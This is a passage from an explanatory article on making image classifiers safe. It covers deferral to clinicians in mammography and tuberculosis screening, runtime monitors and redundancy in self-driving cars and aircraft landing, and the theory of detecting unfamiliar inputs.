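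2. Estimate how often the network and the clinicians are right at each score. Neighbouring scores are averaged together, since there may be few patients with the disease.
3. Find the range of scores in which the clinicians do better.
4. For a new image with a score in that range, use the ordinary clinical reading. Otherwise, use the network's result.

In the 1,000-scan example, such a rule could defer whenever confidence is between 75% and 90%, which picks out the scarred scans without examining the images.

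Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on old records. The table gives sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, followed by specificity, the share of patients without it whom the system clears:

| Test | Clinicians | Network alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, two readers | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| US mammograms, one reader | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
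| Chest X-rays for tuberculosis, one of five commercial networks | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |

The UK test covered 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. CoDoC would have called back 41 women in every 1,000 for further tests instead of 48, and cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false alarms, though the specificities in the table imply closer to 20%. The US result is less certain because the test set contained only about 30 patients with cancer.

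The clinicians and the network don't always have complementary strengths. CoDoC gave no significant improvement for two of the five tuberculosis networks, both of which were much better than the radiologists. The researchers then allowed CoDoC up to ten separate score ranges and let it choose them using the test answers. It still barely improved on the networks, so no rule based only on their scores could have helped much. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

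### Mammography trials

CoDoC's results come from simulations, but several European screening programmes have tried related designs on real patients. These designs differ in how much of the reading they leave to people.

In the German study PRAIM, radiologists still read every examination. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where two radiologists normally read each set of mammograms independently. Software built from convolutional networks tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist, a feature called "normal triaging". It also provided a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted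 the radiologist to look again.

The safety net showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, and in 204 of those cases the woman had breast cancer. Radiologists also caught the software's misses, finding 20 cancers among the examinations it had tagged as normal.

After statistical adjustment, screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and slightly fewer women had to return for further tests. But PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it mainly for examinations already tagged as normal, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 with the software and 6.0 without it, so much of the reported gain depends on how well the adjustment corrected for radiologists' choices. More than half of the additional cancers were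 ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous. Eisemann and colleagues say it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn whether finding them prevents later cancers.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Its software, Transpara, is also based on a convolutional network, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026). It gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, two read those that scored 10, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers than standard double reading, with 44% less reading work.

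MASAI also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that the software was no more than 20% worse, and it did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This is the best evidence so far that software can safely decide how much human attention an ordinary mammogram gets.

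A Spanish trial tested an AI strategy much closer to pure deferral. No radiologist would read an examination that the software classed as low risk, and two would read each of the others with the software's help. The trial applied this strategy and ordinary double reading to the same women, so double reading could still catch a cancer that the AI strategy missed. According to the abstract reproduced on cancer.fr, the AI strategy reduced reading work by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. However, the number of women called back for further tests rose by 14.8%, more than the trial's limit allowed. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the share of recalled women who had cancer did not fall.

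Software can also refer a patient to a better test instead of another reader. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, describes a trial of women whose mammograms were negative but whom AI judged to be at high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who also had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. A still larger trial has just begun in England and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

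### Workload and tired readers

A hospital can defer only as many cases as its radiologists can read. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two deferral methods for detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Both reached the same F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but one deferred 36% of patients and the other 69%. With 1,000 X-rays a day, the second method would require 330 more human readings.

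When human readings are scarce, they are most useful on the inputs where the person improves most on the network. Suppose the clinic in the earlier example can manage only 100 readings. Using them on scarred scans reduces the expected errors from 77 to 62, while using them on faint scans raises the errors to 87. A sudden change, such as a faulty scanner, could still produce more deferrals than the staff can read. The clinic would then have to delay results or let the network answer cases it should have deferred.

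The person's accuracy can also change after the system has learned it. If the radiologist gets tired and accuracy on scarred scans falls from 95% to 75%, the old rule still sends those scans to the radiologist. Expected errors then rise to 87, ten more than if the network read everything. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) is one of several recent papers on experts who change.

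Deferral itself may cause such a change. A radiologist who normally finds six cancers in 1,000 mammograms will find many more per 1,000 once software has removed the easy cases. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that this higher rate may subconsciously shift the radiologist's threshold for calling something suspicious. The estimate of q would then come from working conditions that no longer exist.

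CoDoC's results are somewhat reassuring. Dvijotham and colleagues tested it with UK radiologists whose decisions had not been used to build the deferral rule, and it improved sensitivity or specificity for each of them. But the test used past decisions from ordinary screening, so it can't show how the same radiologists would read a list made up only of deferred cases.

### Trusting the software too much, or too little

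People may also give too much weight to a machine's answer, a tendency called automation bias. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes a controlled experiment on brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in a blood vessel, in 20 scans. They read each scan once with AI marks and once without. Some of the marks pointed to harmless features, and the table shows how often readers rated those scans as entirely normal:

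| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Experience seems to have protected the readers in this experiment, but 30 readings are too few to rely on. Experience helped only partly in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. In that experiment, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the least and most experienced groups both chose the right grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group chose the right grade about 20% of the time and the most experienced group about 46%.

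In both experiments, the person saw the machine's answer before deciding. Pure deferral, as in CoDoC, avoids this problem because clinicians read deferred images as usual, without the network's opinion. Trials that combine human and machine opinions can also have the person decide first. PRAIM's safety net alerted radiologists only after they had made a decision. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that in the British GEMINI study, none of the regular readers could see the AI's opinion. If they cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged for recall, a panel of senior readers reviewed her case.

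PRAIM's "normal" tag, however, was visible from the start. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Much of this difference may be sensible, since the tagged images were easier. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tags may reduce false alarms through automation bias, but the same bias could lead a radiologist to overlook a cancer that the software missed.

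Readers can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing good advice. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected 1,156 of the safety net's 2,233 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of the women in those rejected cases had cancer.

### Cases the network never defers

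All these methods assume that the system can identify which cases to pass on. Mozannar and Sontag's training examples come from a single distribution, and the "defer" output reflects how well the person did on those examples. The "none" label in open-set recognition, by contrast, is trained on images outside the known classes. An image of a novel class may resemble familiar ones that the network classifies well. The system then won't defer it, even if a person would recognise the problem at once.

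CoDoC illustrates the difficulty because it uses only the network's score to decide whether to defer. Suppose a chest X-ray shows a lung tumour, for which a tuberculosis network has no label. If the network gives it the same low score as a healthy chest, CoDoC has to treat the two X-rays identically. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that a radiologist may notice diseases that these networks don't classify. Their test could not measure how often relying on the network would miss such diseases, because it counted "abnormal but not tuberculosis" and "normal" as the same answer.

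When a mammography network was moved to a US screening centre that had not supplied its training data, it became less accurate. CoDoC still outperformed both the network and the local radiologists after its deferral rule was fitted to cases from the new centre. A hospital can refit the rule after buying a scanner, provided it notices that conditions have changed and has enough confirmed diagnoses.

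Live use suggests that such refitting will be needed regularly. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when Google's mammography system ran at 12 British sites, without influencing care, the images differed enough from earlier data that its threshold needed recalibration. A software update can create a similar need. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of Transpara on the same mammograms. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. A rule such as MASAI's, which sends only mammograms with the top score to two radiologists, would therefore select different women after the update.

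The screening trials measured cancers found, women recalled, radiologists' reading workload and, in MASAI, interval cancers. None of these outcomes measures how the software handles classes it wasn't trained on. With so many women taking part, some of the mammograms must have been unusual, but the results don't show what the software did with them.

A designer could also defer every image with a high OOD score, but the person would not see the unfamiliar images that the detector missed. CORE, the best of the scores compared earlier, missed 59% of unfamiliar images on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. If a detector had the same error rates in a clinic where 10 of 1,000 images were unfamiliar, the radiologist would receive about 4 of those 10, along with about 50 false alarms.

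Alternatively, people can keep reading the images that the software rates as easy, as PRAIM's radiologists did. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, the gain in cancer detection would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%, with 57% less reading. By that measure, human reading of the easy cases adds little. But the calculation counts only breast cancers, which the software was built to detect, and leaves out anything else a radiologist might have noticed. Under the Spanish trial's AI strategy, no radiologist would look at a strange image that received a low risk score.

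## The case for safety outside the classifier

Abstention, open-set recognition and human deferral all let some wrong labels through. Safety engineers expect such errors, just as they expect sensors, brakes and people to fail, so they ask whether the whole vehicle stays safe when one part fails. On this view, a convolutional network doesn't have to be trustworthy on its own, as long as the rest of the system keeps a wrong label from hurting anyone.

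The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the full report behind Dietterich's remarks on novelty, takes this position. It contrasts a leading image classifier's 97% accuracy with the one-in-a-billion error rate that safety engineers commonly require, and concludes that machine learning alone cannot meet that requirement. A system that combines several safeguards might meet it. If six safeguards each failed 3% of the time, independently of one another, all six would fail together less than once in a billion times. Real safeguards are rarely so independent, but the calculation shows why engineers add safeguards instead of waiting for a perfect network.

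Some robotaxi companies already assess safety this way. According to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), Zoox adds up the risks from its hardware, software and operations, then compares the total with crash data for human drivers.

### Restricting where the system works

The simplest safeguard is a narrow operational design domain (ODD). George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, told the organization that safety engineers restrict a system's domain until it performs safely, while machine learning researchers want models that work everywhere. A car that drives only on freeways, in daylight and good weather, will meet fewer kinds of objects than one that drives anywhere.

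The car also has to recognise when it is leaving its ODD. It can check its position by GPS, but it may need a camera and a trained network to recognise fog. The National Academies point out that any errors in that network will affect the decision about whether to drive. Even a narrow ODD can't rule out a mattress falling off a van on an approved road.

### Avoiding an object without naming it

A car can avoid hitting a mattress without identifying it. Zoox (2025) describes test vehicles that combine cameras and lidar with radar, which measures an object's distance and speed. If the camera software labels the mattress a stop sign, the lidar can still detect a solid object in the lane.

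*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from industrial robots. To keep a robot from hitting a person, a monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects, whether it is a person, a box or a wall.

For a car travelling at speed v, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

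where t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 m/s², a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) needs about 26 metres, and one at 30 m/s needs 90. If the lidar reliably detects a mattress only within 60 metres, the car can stop in time from 24 m/s (86 km/h) but not from 30. A lower speed limit in the ODD can therefore compensate for a sensor's short range.

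An occupancy grid combines many sensor readings without classifying any object. The software divides the area around the car into small cells and estimates the probability that each contains something solid. A laser pulse that bounces back from a cell raises that probability, and one that passes through lowers it. Suppose a cell starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and each returning pulse multiplies the odds by 4. After three returns, the odds are 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. This calculation assumes that errors in the readings are unrelated, which would be false if dirt on the sensor affected all of them.

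The software can also compare successive grids to estimate how an object is moving. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions when it changed her label. A tracker based only on occupied space has no labels, so it would not have discarded her positions for that reason.

Companies have sought patents on detecting unknown objects. *Systems and Methods for Identifying Unknown Instances* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2021), an application from Uber's self-driving subsidiary UATC, describes a method that computes features from a sensor's three-dimensional points and identifies both known and unknown objects. Amazon, which owns Zoox, has applied for a patent with a related aim. According to TechNews' *Amazon 自駕車新專利* (2026), it is meant to make a self-driving system signal when there is something on the road it has never seen. Neither application shows that any car on the road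 uses the method or that it works well enough.

### A monitor with a simpler controller

A runtime monitor watches the system while it operates and can overrule it. One common arrangement pairs a complicated planner, which drives the car almost all the time, with a simple controller that can only brake. It works as follows:

1. The planner proposes a movement for the next tenth of a second.
2. The monitor predicts where the car would be afterwards, and how fast it would be going.
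3. If the car could still stop before the nearest obstacle, the monitor allows the movement.
4. If not, the simple controller brakes immediately.

At a steady 15 m/s, the car travels 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second. With the stopping distance above, the monitor would intervene once an obstacle was less than about 28 metres ahead. This protection depends only on the distance measurement, the monitor and the brakes, so the planner can contain neural networks that nobody fully understands. Ferreira and colleagues consider simplicity key to such monitors, since engineers can make a simple component highly reliable.

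A second channel helps only if the design gives it priority when the two channels disagree. In Tempe, Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, and in San Francisco, Cruise's software overrode a correct lidar measurement of the bus.

Letting either channel trigger the brakes makes needless braking more common. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss 1 obstacle in 100 and each raise a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 clear scenes, and their errors are independent. If either can trigger the brakes, the car misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 but brakes needlessly in about 2 of every 1,000 clear scenes. If both must agree, needless braking falls to 1 in a million clear scenes, but the car misses about 2 obstacles in 100, about twice as many as either system would miss alone.

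### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

A braking rule checks what the vehicle is about to do. Other monitors check the network itself and discard outputs they classify as unsafe. Researchers often test these monitors by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs, but *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor's real purpose is to catch wrong predictions.

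They define a model's scope as the set of inputs that it labels correctly:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the network's label for input x and Ω(x) is the correct label. An ideal monitor accepts every input in the network's scope, meaning those where the two labels match, and rejects all others. Guérin and colleagues call this task out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection. Which inputs the monitor should reject depends on the network, because a better network has a larger scope.

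Suppose a sign classifier processes 1,000 images:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 870, mostly clear signs | 30, such as half-hidden signs |
| Unfamiliar | 60, such as readable signs in fog | 40, such as mattresses and misread signs in fog |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs rejects the whole bottom row. It catches 40 of the 70 errors, misses the other 30 and discards 60 correct labels. An imperfect monitor might catch 35 of the errors on unfamiliar images and 15 on familiar ones, while discarding 30 correct labels, 10 of them on unfamiliar images. It would miss only 20 errors and discard half as many correct labels as the perfect detector. But it would reject just 45 of the 100 unfamiliar images, so it would score far below the perfect detector on a test of novelty detection.

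Guérin and colleagues measured the difference on real networks, using three standard collections of small images as familiar data. They paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images: three of novel classes, three with changed brightness, blur or pixelation, and three of adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the network. Running each pairing on two convolutional designs gave 54 tests. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect detector and count the errors it missed.

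Even in the tests with novel classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. In the other tests, it caught a smaller share and also discarded many correct labels. One network was 93.7% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and still 80.4% accurate after a moderate increase in brightness, so a detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct labels for every wrong one.

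The result for novel classes depends on the mix of images. In a test with 10,000 familiar and 10,000 novel images, a network that is 94% accurate on familiar images misclassifies 600 of them and all 10,000 novel ones. A perfect novelty detector would therefore miss about 6% of the errors. If only 1 image in 100 is novel, the same detector would miss about 86%, because most of the errors are then on familiar images. Where novel objects are rare, Guérin and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger than their own figures suggest.

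Which monitor looks best also depends on whether the test is catching the network's errors or detecting unfamiliar images. In a comparison of six monitors, including softmax confidence, energy and Mahalanobis distance, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. This method records the range of feature values seen in training and rejects anything beyond it. When a simple version left out training images that the network had misclassified, the share of errors it caught rose on average from 75% to 77%, and the share of its rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%.

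Counting errors gives a harmless mistake the same weight as a fatal one, so a designer still has to decide which errors matter. Guérin and colleagues also recommend including unfamiliar images in the tests, but this helps only with the kinds of unfamiliar images that the testers can imagine.

### Three monitors for landing an aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tried several monitors together on an aviation task in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which shares three authors with Guérin's paper. A small convolutional object detector, YOLOv5-n, had to find the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. The researchers trained and tested it on synthetic images from Google Earth Studio, using different runways for the test. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew any box that did not match it closely.

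They compared three monitors:

- The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against fixed limits. For example, the aircraft had to be within 3 nautical miles of the runway and rolled no more than 10 degrees to either side.
- The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are). It rejected images with values that were extreme compared with the training set.
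- The OMS monitor looked inside the detector. It recorded the ranges of internal values that accompanied correct detections in training, and rejected detections outside those ranges.

The first two can reject an image before the detector runs, while the third needs the detector's output. The table below shows the results per 1,000 images on the main test of 2,212 images. The last column is calculated from the study's figures.

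| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct results discarded | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 74 | 127 | 203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement each other, since together they catch almost half of the errors. But the monitors do so partly by rejecting many images, 408 of every 1,000. Rejecting that many at random would catch about 82 errors, and the monitors catch 97. The system's answers on the images it accepts are therefore only slightly more reliable than they would be with no monitor.

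In a second experiment, they damaged the test images in five ways, at three levels of severity, and ran the OOD and OMS monitors on them. These are some of the results, again per 1,000 images:

| Damage | Errors with no monitor | Caught by OOD monitor | Correct results it discarded | Caught by OMS monitor | Correct results it discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest brightness change | 605 | 605 | 395 | 204 | 98 |
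| Mildest fog | 242 | 89 | 311 | 50 | 76 |
| Medium frosted blur | 386 | 60 | 134 | 62 | 108 |
| Mildest random noise | 319 | 319 | 679 | 39 | 114 |
| Strongest random noise | 816 | 816 | 184 | 47 | 85 |

Under the strongest brightness change, the OOD monitor rejected every image and so caught every error. With mild noise, it rejected nearly all the images, although the detector was still right on about two-thirds of them. The OMS monitor caught fewer than 6% of the errors under the strongest noise. Dario and colleagues explain that this monitor relies on the detector's internal values, so damage that disrupts the detector can disrupt the monitor too.

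This result complicates Guérin's argument without contradicting it. Errors caught may be the right measure of success, but in heavy noise the monitor designed only to detect unusual images caught far more of them. Dario and colleagues recommend using both kinds of monitor in sequence, so that the first removes clearly abnormal images and the second checks the rest.

The monitors were simple, and better ones may do much better. The study also judged each image separately, but a landing aircraft takes many images and can do without some, provided the next ones are not bad for the same reason. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

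### Slowing down, looking again and retraining

Rejecting an image does less harm if the vehicle can get a better one. The National Academies recommend that each learned component report its uncertainty, and that the vehicle respond by acting more cautiously and gathering more information. If the car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and move closer. At half the distance, the object covers about four times as many pixels. At night, the car can also turn up its headlights. If the object is unfamiliar and looks capable of moving, the car should give it plenty of room.

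This only works if the reported uncertainty is accurate. When a component predicts with 99% confidence that a pedestrian will move to one of several places, the pedestrian should end up in one of them 99% of the time. The National Academies also want each learned component to have its own novelty detector, but they acknowledge a paradox in building one. If developers can collect examples of a novel object, they will usually want to train the network to recognise it, and then it is no longer novel.

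Their longer-term remedy is the outer loop of detection and retraining that Dietterich described. For a new type of vehicle, developers may also have to change the planning software, because recognising the vehicle doesn't tell the car how to behave around it. The National Academies want a separate team to check the result using data it collects itself.

The outer loop helps the next car that meets the object, but not the first. It also can't start unless a detector, driver or crash report brings the object to the developers' attention. Until retraining is complete, cars need safeguards that work without recognising the object, such as the braking rule.

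### Shared blind spots and plastic bags

The strongest objection to relying on redundancy is that several sensors can fail for the same reason. In the earlier example, a car with two independent channels missed 1 obstacle in 10,000. If 1 obstacle in 1,000 appears in conditions that blind both channels, the miss rate rises to about 11 in 10,000. Adding a third sensor won't help much if the same conditions blind it too. Smoke is a plausible example. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, recorded a recall of 105 Zoox systems because the software might fail to detect heavy smoke. Designers therefore can't simply multiply the failure rates of separate parts, and have to look for common causes of failure.

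An obstacle detector that does not use object classes can also be too cautious. A detector using lidar may register a plastic bag drifting across a freeway as an obstacle, and braking hard for it could cause a rear-end crash. Ferreira and colleagues warn that rules based on raw sensor data can be too conservative, or even unusable.

The car could ignore the bag if its classifier were confident enough that the object was harmless. Suppose that hitting something solid is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly. By the same reasoning as Chow's rule, the car should brake unless the probability that the object is harmless is above 99.9%. For an unfamiliar object, the classifier's confidence may be wrong. A cautious designer can therefore let the classifier add reasons to brake but rarely let it cancel them, which means the car will stop for some bags.

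Some monitors and obstacle detectors are themselves trained networks. The Daily Upside's *Tesla patent could fix phantom braking as it continues autonomous ambitions* describes an approach that uses trained models to work out from camera images whether objects have mass, so that the car can ignore shadows and reflections. Such a model doesn't need to identify an object, but it could still mistake an unfamiliar one for empty space. It may also share a camera and some of its training data with the classifier it is meant to back up.

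A trained monitor can still be worth having if it makes different mistakes from the network it watches. Fixed rules are easier to verify, and Dario and colleagues note that engineers can certify monitors built from them. But in the landing study, the fixed rules caught fewer than a quarter of the detector's errors, because most of them happened when the aircraft was where it should have been.

Some labels also have no physical substitute. A lidar can show that the junction ahead is clear, but a car that fails to recognise the stop sign may still drive into crossing traffic. Better maps could show where permanent signs are, but not one that a road crew put up that morning. Medical imaging has no equivalent of the braking rule, so when the network labels a tumour as healthy tissue, the patient's protection must come from another test or another reader.

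## Can unfamiliar inputs be detected reliably?

Abstention, open-set recognition and deferral to a human can handle an unfamiliar input only if the system detects that the input is unfamiliar. How well networks do this varies widely between tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large transformer that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the best detector accepted 1.2% of the unfamiliar images in one test and 65.0% in another.

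Researchers disagree about why the detection results are poor. Some blame the detectors or the tests, both of which can be improved. Others think a classifier trained only on familiar images often lacks the information needed to detect unfamiliar ones.

### What no detector can learn

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* when an algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn to detect unfamiliar data. They call detection learnable if, as the training set grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that its family of classifiers can achieve. The same algorithm must do this in every situation in a set of possible ones, because the developer doesn't know which one the system will face.

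If every possible image were a point on a map, familiar images would occupy one region and unfamiliar images another. The training images all lie in the familiar region, and the detection algorithm has to draw that region's border using only those points.

Familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, so the same image could be either. A real stop sign and a picture of one on the back of a van might look identical to a camera. The best answer for that image depends on how often each occurs, and the training examples contain no information about the vans. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable across every possible situation, because some situations include this kind of overlap.

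Detection remains difficult even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs occupy separate regions, because the training examples don't show which region the gaps between them belong to. An algorithm that treats the gaps as familiar may accept a mattress that falls into one, while an algorithm that treats them as unfamiliar will reject new stop signs. Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be impossible in this case too, depending on the family of classifiers. For classifiers built from fully connected networks, detection can be learned only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

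Digital images technically meet that condition because only finitely many are possible. But a CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different images. A guarantee that depends on this number being finite may not apply to any training set that people could collect.

The results are better for far out-of-distribution inputs. Fang and colleagues show in theory that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

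### When more data are enough

Detectors work reasonably well on many benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with these pessimistic theorems. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) tries to explain the discrepancy by distinguishing uniform from non-uniform learnability. If detection is uniformly learnable, a developer can calculate in advance how many training images are enough to reach a target error, whatever the data. If it is only non-uniformly learnable, the algorithm can still reach that error with enough images, but the number depends on the data and has no fixed limit.

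Suppose the developer knows that every unfamiliar image lies more than some distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept an image only if it lies within τ of a familiar training image, which rules out every unfamiliar image. Its only errors are false alarms on familiar images that lie farther than τ from all the training images, and these become rarer as the training set grows.

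For example, suppose stop signs range in redness from 5 to 10 and τ is 1. A detector trained on signs at 5, 6.5 and 10 accepts values from 4 to 7.5 and from 9 to 11. It wrongly rejects a real sign with a redness of 8 until the training set includes another sign near that value.

If the familiar region could be any size, no fixed number of pins is sure to cover it, so detection is only non-uniformly learnable. If the developer also knows a maximum size for the region, detection becomes uniformly learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri worked through several such assumptions:

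| What the developer knows | Does enough data always work? | Can the developer calculate how much is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The regions do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of familiar or unfamiliar data changes smoothly at a known rate | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
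| They do not overlap, and the familiar region has no dents or holes | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The same, with familiar data spread continuously instead of piled up on the edge | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

The last two rows concern a familiar region with no dents or holes, where the algorithm can stretch a rubber band around the pins and accept everything inside it. This fails if the region is a disc and nearly all familiar images lie exactly on its rim, because the band runs straight between neighboring pins and leaves out almost all of the rim. The problem disappears if the familiar data are spread continuously over the region.

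Garov and Chaudhuri also strengthened one of the negative results by disproving a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable for sufficiently simple families of rules if one of the rules is perfect. Their counterexample is a family in which each rule accepts every point on a line except one. No finite set of examples can reveal which point is missing. If one input in ten is unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below 9% in every case where familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, while simply accepting every input gives an error of 10%.

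These guarantees are hard to apply to photographs. A developer rarely knows τ, and the number of circles needed grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. Dividing each side of a region into ten parts gives 100 cells in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty. Detectors therefore usually measure distance between a network's features, which are far fewer than the pixels, but these features may leave out what makes an object unfamiliar.

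### Unusual features and unsure labels

Some detectors measure whether an image's features are unusual, and others measure whether the network is unsure of the label. Neither directly measures whether the image comes from a different source than the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this mismatch is common and has no simple fix.

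A ResNet-18, a type of convolutional network, learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When it was shown dogs, the features it computed for them overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. Fur and four legs are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network did not need to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

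A network's confidence can be low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones. For example, an ordinary ImageNet photograph may show a desk, a keyboard and a mouse, all of which are ImageNet classes, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate. Li and colleagues found that detectors based on logits distinguished such photographs from images of novel classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks' confidence was also as high on striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as on familiar images. Across 14 convolutional and transformer models, these detectors had an average FPR@95 above 60%.

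The right question has an exact form. Let p(x) be the probability density of image x in the familiar data, q(x) its density in the unfamiliar data, and π the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. By Bayes' rule,

P(unfamiliar | x) = π q(x) / (π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x))

A softmax classifier estimates none of these quantities, because its probabilities only compare the known labels with one another. Generative models learn the distribution of the familiar data, so they can estimate p(x). But they do not estimate q(x), and a better estimate of p(x) can make detection worse.

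Li and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. Familiar inputs are centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2. A detector that models the familiar data perfectly scores inputs as stranger the further they are from 0, and its AUROC is 0.86. Moving the centre of its model far to the left makes the model fit the familiar data very badly, but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because larger numbers now score as stranger and the unfamiliar inputs happen to be larger. Detection with real features from a ResNet-50 also improved as the researchers made their model of the familiar features less accurate.

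### A detector that has seen the answers

A detector can fail because the features lack the necessary information or because the detector uses them badly. To distinguish these causes, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested whether it could tell new examples apart. They did this for two convolutional networks and two transformers, using three collections of unfamiliar images.

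On the harder collections, even the oracle could not separate the two kinds of image clearly. If its AUROC is 0.90, Li and colleagues count the remaining 0.10 as error that no detector using those features can avoid. That claim is slightly too strong, because their oracle can only draw a flat boundary through the features, and a curved one might do better. The estimate is still useful because the oracle has information that no real detector would have.

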